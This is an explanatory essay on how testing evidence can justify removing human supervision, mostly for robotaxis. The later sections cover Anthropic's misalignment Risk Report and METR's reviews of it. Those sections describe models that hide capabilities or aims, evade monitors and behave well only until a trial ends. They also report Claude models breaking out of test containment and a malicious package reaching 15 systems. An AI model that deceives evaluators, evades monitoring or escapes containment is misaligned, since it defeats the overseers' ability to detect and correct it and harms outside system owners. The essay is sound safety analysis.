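Measuring a good reviewer's miss rate takes many planted failures. Suppose safety drivers miss 3 of 300 planted failures. Their miss rate is probably about 1%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 2.9%. If the supervised car crashes once per million miles, the car alone could crash anywhere from 35 to 480 times per million miles, even if the planted failures perfectly match the real ones.

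Planted failures usually aren't representative of real ones. In the earlier example with missed queues and swerves, staging the wrong mix made the car look more than four times safer than it was. Frequent planted failures also keep people unusually alert, so they miss fewer failures than they normally would. This makes the car alone look worse than it is, because the company divides the crash rate from supervised driving by too small a miss rate. It also makes the supervised test look safer than it is, which is the more immediate danger.

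Planted failures are best used to test whether a human backup helps much, which is how Anthropic used them. But if the human catches few of them, that is not evidence that the agent is safe.

### Test where nobody needs to step in

On a closed course or in simulation, engineers can let a mistake play out without a backup driver intervening and see whether the car recovers, stops somewhere sensible, or drags a dummy along the road. They can also test the car against far more hazards than it would meet in traffic.

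Suppose a car meets a hazard every 50 miles on average, and the hazards are of 20 equally common kinds. Engineers stage each kind 300 times, and the car handles all 6,000 runs. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that it fails at fewer than one hazard in 2,000, or about once every 100,000 miles. Road testing would take 300,000 clean driverless miles to support the same conclusion, or 30 million clean miles with a safety driver who catches 99% of failures.

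All of this depends on the staged hazards being as hard to handle as the real ones, and on the 20 staged kinds covering every kind that occurs in real use. Cruise's engineers, for example, would have needed to think of a pedestrian trapped under the car for their tests to cover that hazard.

The containment also has to hold. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that all four cases in which Claude models got into real systems came from tests built by the same outside partner. Tests that depend on one partner's setup can all share the same flaw, and running more of them doesn't make the containment more trustworthy.

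### Start where mistakes do the least harm

Eventually the company has to let the system act alone in the real world, and it makes sense to start where mistakes are mild or reversible. A coding agent might first work unsupervised on a copy of a project, where someone can undo its changes, and only much later send emails or change a live database.

SFCTA's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* (2025) sets out such a path for robotaxis:

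| Stage | Miles needed to enter | Cars per 250,000 residents | Where and when | Top speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Testing with a safety driver | None | 100 | Almost anywhere, any time | 65 mph |
| Driverless pilot, no fares | 2 million with a driver | 50 | Mostly quiet residential areas, evenings | 25 mph |
| Paid service, phase 1 | 1 million driverless | 100 | Mostly quiet residential areas, evenings | 25 mph |
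| Paid service, phase 2 | 2 million driverless | 500 | Outside the urban core, midday and evenings | 35 mph |
| Paid service, phase 3 | 5 million driverless | 1,000 | Almost anywhere, any time | 65 mph |

A company must also stay within limits on crashes, long stops, retrievals and blocked emergency crews, and the regulator can send it back a stage if it exceeds them. SFCTA interprets the supervised record correctly. It expects cars with a trained driver aboard to crash less often than human drivers do, so it treats a higher crash rate as a "red flag" and a lower one as no great achievement.

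The mileage gates can't prove much about crashes. The framework's placeholder limit is 132 property-damage crashes per 100 million miles, the national average for human drivers. In SFCTA's simulated example, a company had one such crash in its first 309,000 driverless miles, which put it well over the limit and on provisional status. A company as safe as human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of at least one such crash over that distance.

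Over a million miles, a company meets this limit with at most one crash and fails with two or more. A company as safe as human drivers would fail 38% of the time, while one twice as dangerous would pass 26% of the time.

SFCTA would probably not dispute this. Its expert advisers distinguished risk management, which limits how many people are exposed to danger, from statistical proof of safety, and the framework is mainly about risk management. Fifty slow cars on quiet streets can't do much harm while everyone waits for better evidence. But you can't infer much from their record about how safe a thousand cars would be downtown at rush hour, so each stage has to produce its own evidence.

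### How fast can the fleet grow?

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) show how to calculate how quickly a clean driverless record justifies more driving. They consider how likely a car is to complete its next stretch of driving without a mishap, meaning an accident caused by a fault in its self-driving functions. This is a more modest question than how often the car will crash over its lifetime.

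The calculation uses conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method that Zhao and colleagues applied to road testing. Let P be the engineers' confidence, before any driverless operation, that the car has no dangerous fault. The car then completes some amount of driverless operation without a mishap, and the company wants to do k times as much again. If the car does have a fault, let x be the chance that it would have got this far without a mishap. Then:

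chance of no mishap in the next stretch = (P + (1 − P) × x^(1 + k)) ÷ (P + (1 − P) × x)

Nobody knows x, so the method uses the value that gives the lowest answer. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to show up in the next, longer period.

Say the engineers are 80% confident in the car, it has driven for one clean month, and they want three more. The risk of a mishap in those three months is highest if x, a faulty car's chance of getting through a month without one, is about 0.6. The chance that the car is faulty was 20%, and the clean month lowers it to about 13% (0.12 ÷ 0.92). A faulty car would get through three more months only 22% of the time (0.6^3), so the overall risk of a mishap is about 13% × 78%, or 10%.

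Bishop and colleagues use these figures for a small test fleet that accepts a 10% risk at each step, which gives k = 3:

| Month | Clean car-months so far | Further car-months this supports | Cars on the road |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | None; the first car relies on earlier tests | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 12 | 9 |
| 4 onwards | 13 | 39 | 9, for about 4.3 months |

No real car is faultless, so in this example "no dangerous fault" means at most one accident per 100 million km. Each car drives 10,000 km a month. A car that just meets the standard adds about 1% to the risk over the first 100 car-months. That is small enough to ignore early on, but not for a large fleet.

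The guarantee is weaker for the first month than for later ones because, with no driverless record yet, the method shows only that the risk is below 20%, the engineers' own estimate of the chance that the car is unsound. The 10% risks don't keep adding up as the fleet grows, though. A sound car will get through every step, so the risk over the whole programme also stays at about 20%.

Only driverless operation fully counts towards the clean record. Thirteen car-months with a safety driver who catches 99% of failures count as 0.13 car-months, which would support about 12 days of driverless operation by one car. Supervised testing is more useful for setting P, because engineers can study the takeovers and fix the faults they find.

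How much further a company can drive depends heavily on P, its starting confidence. A company that wants to be 95% confident about the next stretch can drive another five times the distance it has already covered if it started out 92% confident, the same distance again if it started at 82%, and only a fifth of that distance if it started at 50%. Increasing the clean record a hundredfold would take 3, 7 and 26 such stretches respectively.

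A growing fleet also uses up its allowance faster. With k = 3 and a constant number of cars, one clean year supports three more years. If the company keeps adding cars at a steady rate, one clean year supports only one more, because the larger fleet drives more miles each year.

### What an update or a crash does

The formula assumes that the car's chance of a mishap stays the same. A software update breaks that assumption, so strictly the nine-car fleet should go back to one car. Bishop and colleagues would let the company keep its old record if the company convincingly shows that the update did not make the cars less safe.

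If the engineers are only 95% sure that a software update is harmless, it could add as much as 5 percentage points to the 10% risk they had accepted, so they need a smaller next step. A company that updates its software monthly may never build up a long record on any version. It can limit the damage by trying each update on one or two cars and leaving the rest on the old version.

Safety evidence also misleads when conditions get harder. A summer without safety problems doesn't justify running the service in winter, and a single test car can't sample every district where the fleet will eventually drive.

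After one mishap, the method gives no confidence. This is reasonable early on, since a car that met the standard would have at most a 0.1% chance of an accident in its first 100,000 km. It makes no sense for a large fleet, which will eventually cause an accident even if its cars are very good. Bishop and colleagues therefore recommend the method for the early months of a road vehicle, or for the whole life of a simple machine such as a lorry in a mine. They had not yet worked out what to do when there have been some accidents but too few for ordinary statistics.

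### Putting the evidence together

No single method covers everything, so a company has to combine several in a safety case. Suppose it wants to remove the drivers from cars travelling at up to 25 mph in one district, and claims that these cars will injure fewer people there than human drivers do. It might use shadow mode to show that the software detects pedestrians, closed-course tests to show that the car stays stopped after hitting someone, a few hundred simulated requests to show that remote staff can handle them, and a small driverless fleet to check the predicted crash rate.

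If the claim depends on all four parts and the company is 95% confident in each, its confidence in the whole claim could be as low as 80%. The safety case should also list the changes that would invalidate each part, such as new software or a bigger fleet for the same remote team.

California now requires companies to describe their safety case, covering hardware, software and operations. A company must say which standards and methods it used and how its evidence supports the argument, but it needn't submit all the evidence. The DMV doesn't impose a particular standard because no single one exists for automated driving. It removed the word "completed" from the definition of a safety case because companies are supposed to keep refining the document as the system changes.

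That is sensible for a young technology, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of the DMV's reviewers. A company can describe a simulator well without showing that it is accurate, and the reviewers have to know when to ask for more evidence.

Waymo's twelve release criteria are a good published example of what an argument for removing the human might contain. They cover improper stops as well as collisions, so blocking streets should count against a car even if it rarely crashes. How much it counts depends on thresholds that Waymo has not published.

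### A safety case for AI models

AI companies have started to write similar arguments. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer didn't intend. To support this, it claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that its safeguards would probably stop most of the harm from less pervasive misalignment.

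Layers like these can make a catastrophe look very unlikely if we assume they fail independently. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous hidden abilities, a 5% chance that it is misaligned without anyone knowing, and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail. Multiplying these gives a 0.1% chance of all three. But a model with hidden abilities may also be better at hiding its aims and evading monitors. If the other two chances rise to 20% and 80% for such a model, the combined chance is 1.6%, or 16 times as high.

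METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They put much less weight on the safeguards or the alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

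They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Passing a test is weak evidence of safety if the test would probably have missed the problem. If a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned, passing tests that catch nine in ten misaligned models lowers that chance to about 1%, while passing tests that catch only three in ten lowers it to about 7%.

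Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of the report. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

Limited capability is a good reason to think today's model is safe, but it stops being one when the next model is more capable. This argument is already getting weaker. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) partly relied on it. By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report.

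The capability tests are also becoming too easy for new models. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report's February edition did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. Claude Opus 4.6 had scored close to the maximum on most of the autonomy tests, so the judgement that it was not too capable rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November with much better access to internal data, agreed that the risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

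METR has also used something like bootstrapping. In March, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That is real evidence about ordinary use, but much weaker evidence about a model working for days inside the company that builds it, with more access and fewer people reading its output. A model that can recognise a trial might also behave well until the trial is over.

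### Who bears the risk of going early, and of waiting?

Waiting for better evidence can also hurt people. Waymo's driverless cars have about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than its human benchmark. They drive 4 million miles a week, so taking them off the road would mean about 12 more injury crashes a week if people drove those miles at the benchmark rate instead.

*The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Kalra and Groves, compared letting automated cars onto the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In nearly all the modelled scenarios, the earlier start saved more lives, sometimes hundreds of thousands over the following decades.

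Their argument against demanding perfection is strong, but it gives little support for skipping the tests. It assumes the car is already 10% safer, and before the driver leaves, nobody knows whether that is true.

The stakes also depend on the size of the fleet. At the 2013 human rate, a thousand cars each driving 50,000 miles a year would be involved in about 0.55 deaths a year. Releasing them a year early would save about 0.05 lives if they are 10% safer than human drivers, but cause about five additional deaths if they are ten times as dangerous. On these figures, there is little reason to hurry the release.

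Delaying the first driverless fleet may delay all the later ones. If automated cars eventually do all the driving and are 10% safer than human drivers, they will prevent about 3,300 deaths a year, so a one-year delay in getting there would mean roughly that many more deaths. The case for removing the human early therefore depends mostly on whether later fleets have to wait for the first one's experience, and on whether engineers could learn the same things on a test track.

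Consent also matters. A patient in Utah can decline to use the prescription chatbot, but Elaine Herzberg never agreed to take part in Uber's test, and the woman whom the Cruise car dragged never agreed to take part in Cruise's. SFCTA argues that companies "may not fully internalize the risks and broader costs" of poor performance, which gives them a reason to remove the human too early. A company could reply that nobody consents to sharing the road with learners or drunk drivers either. That is a fair answer if the company can show that its cars are no more dangerous than the traffic they join.

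Removing the human too early can also set back the technology. Bishop and colleagues mention the manufacturer's fear that a single early accident will put the public off. Cruise lost its driverless permits three weeks after one crash and no longer runs robotaxis, so the public never got any safety benefits its cars might eventually have brought.

An automatic checker may stop more harm from AI agents than a user who approves nearly everything, so keeping the human isn't always the cautious choice. But a mistake can still harm outsiders, like the owners of the 15 systems that installed Claude Mythos 5's malicious package.

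Bootstrapping is a compromise that allows an early but small start. It doesn't settle who chooses the starting confidence or the acceptable risk. The company knows the system best but also gains the most from a high confidence estimate, so a regulator should at least see the reasons for the estimate and be able to insist on a lower one.
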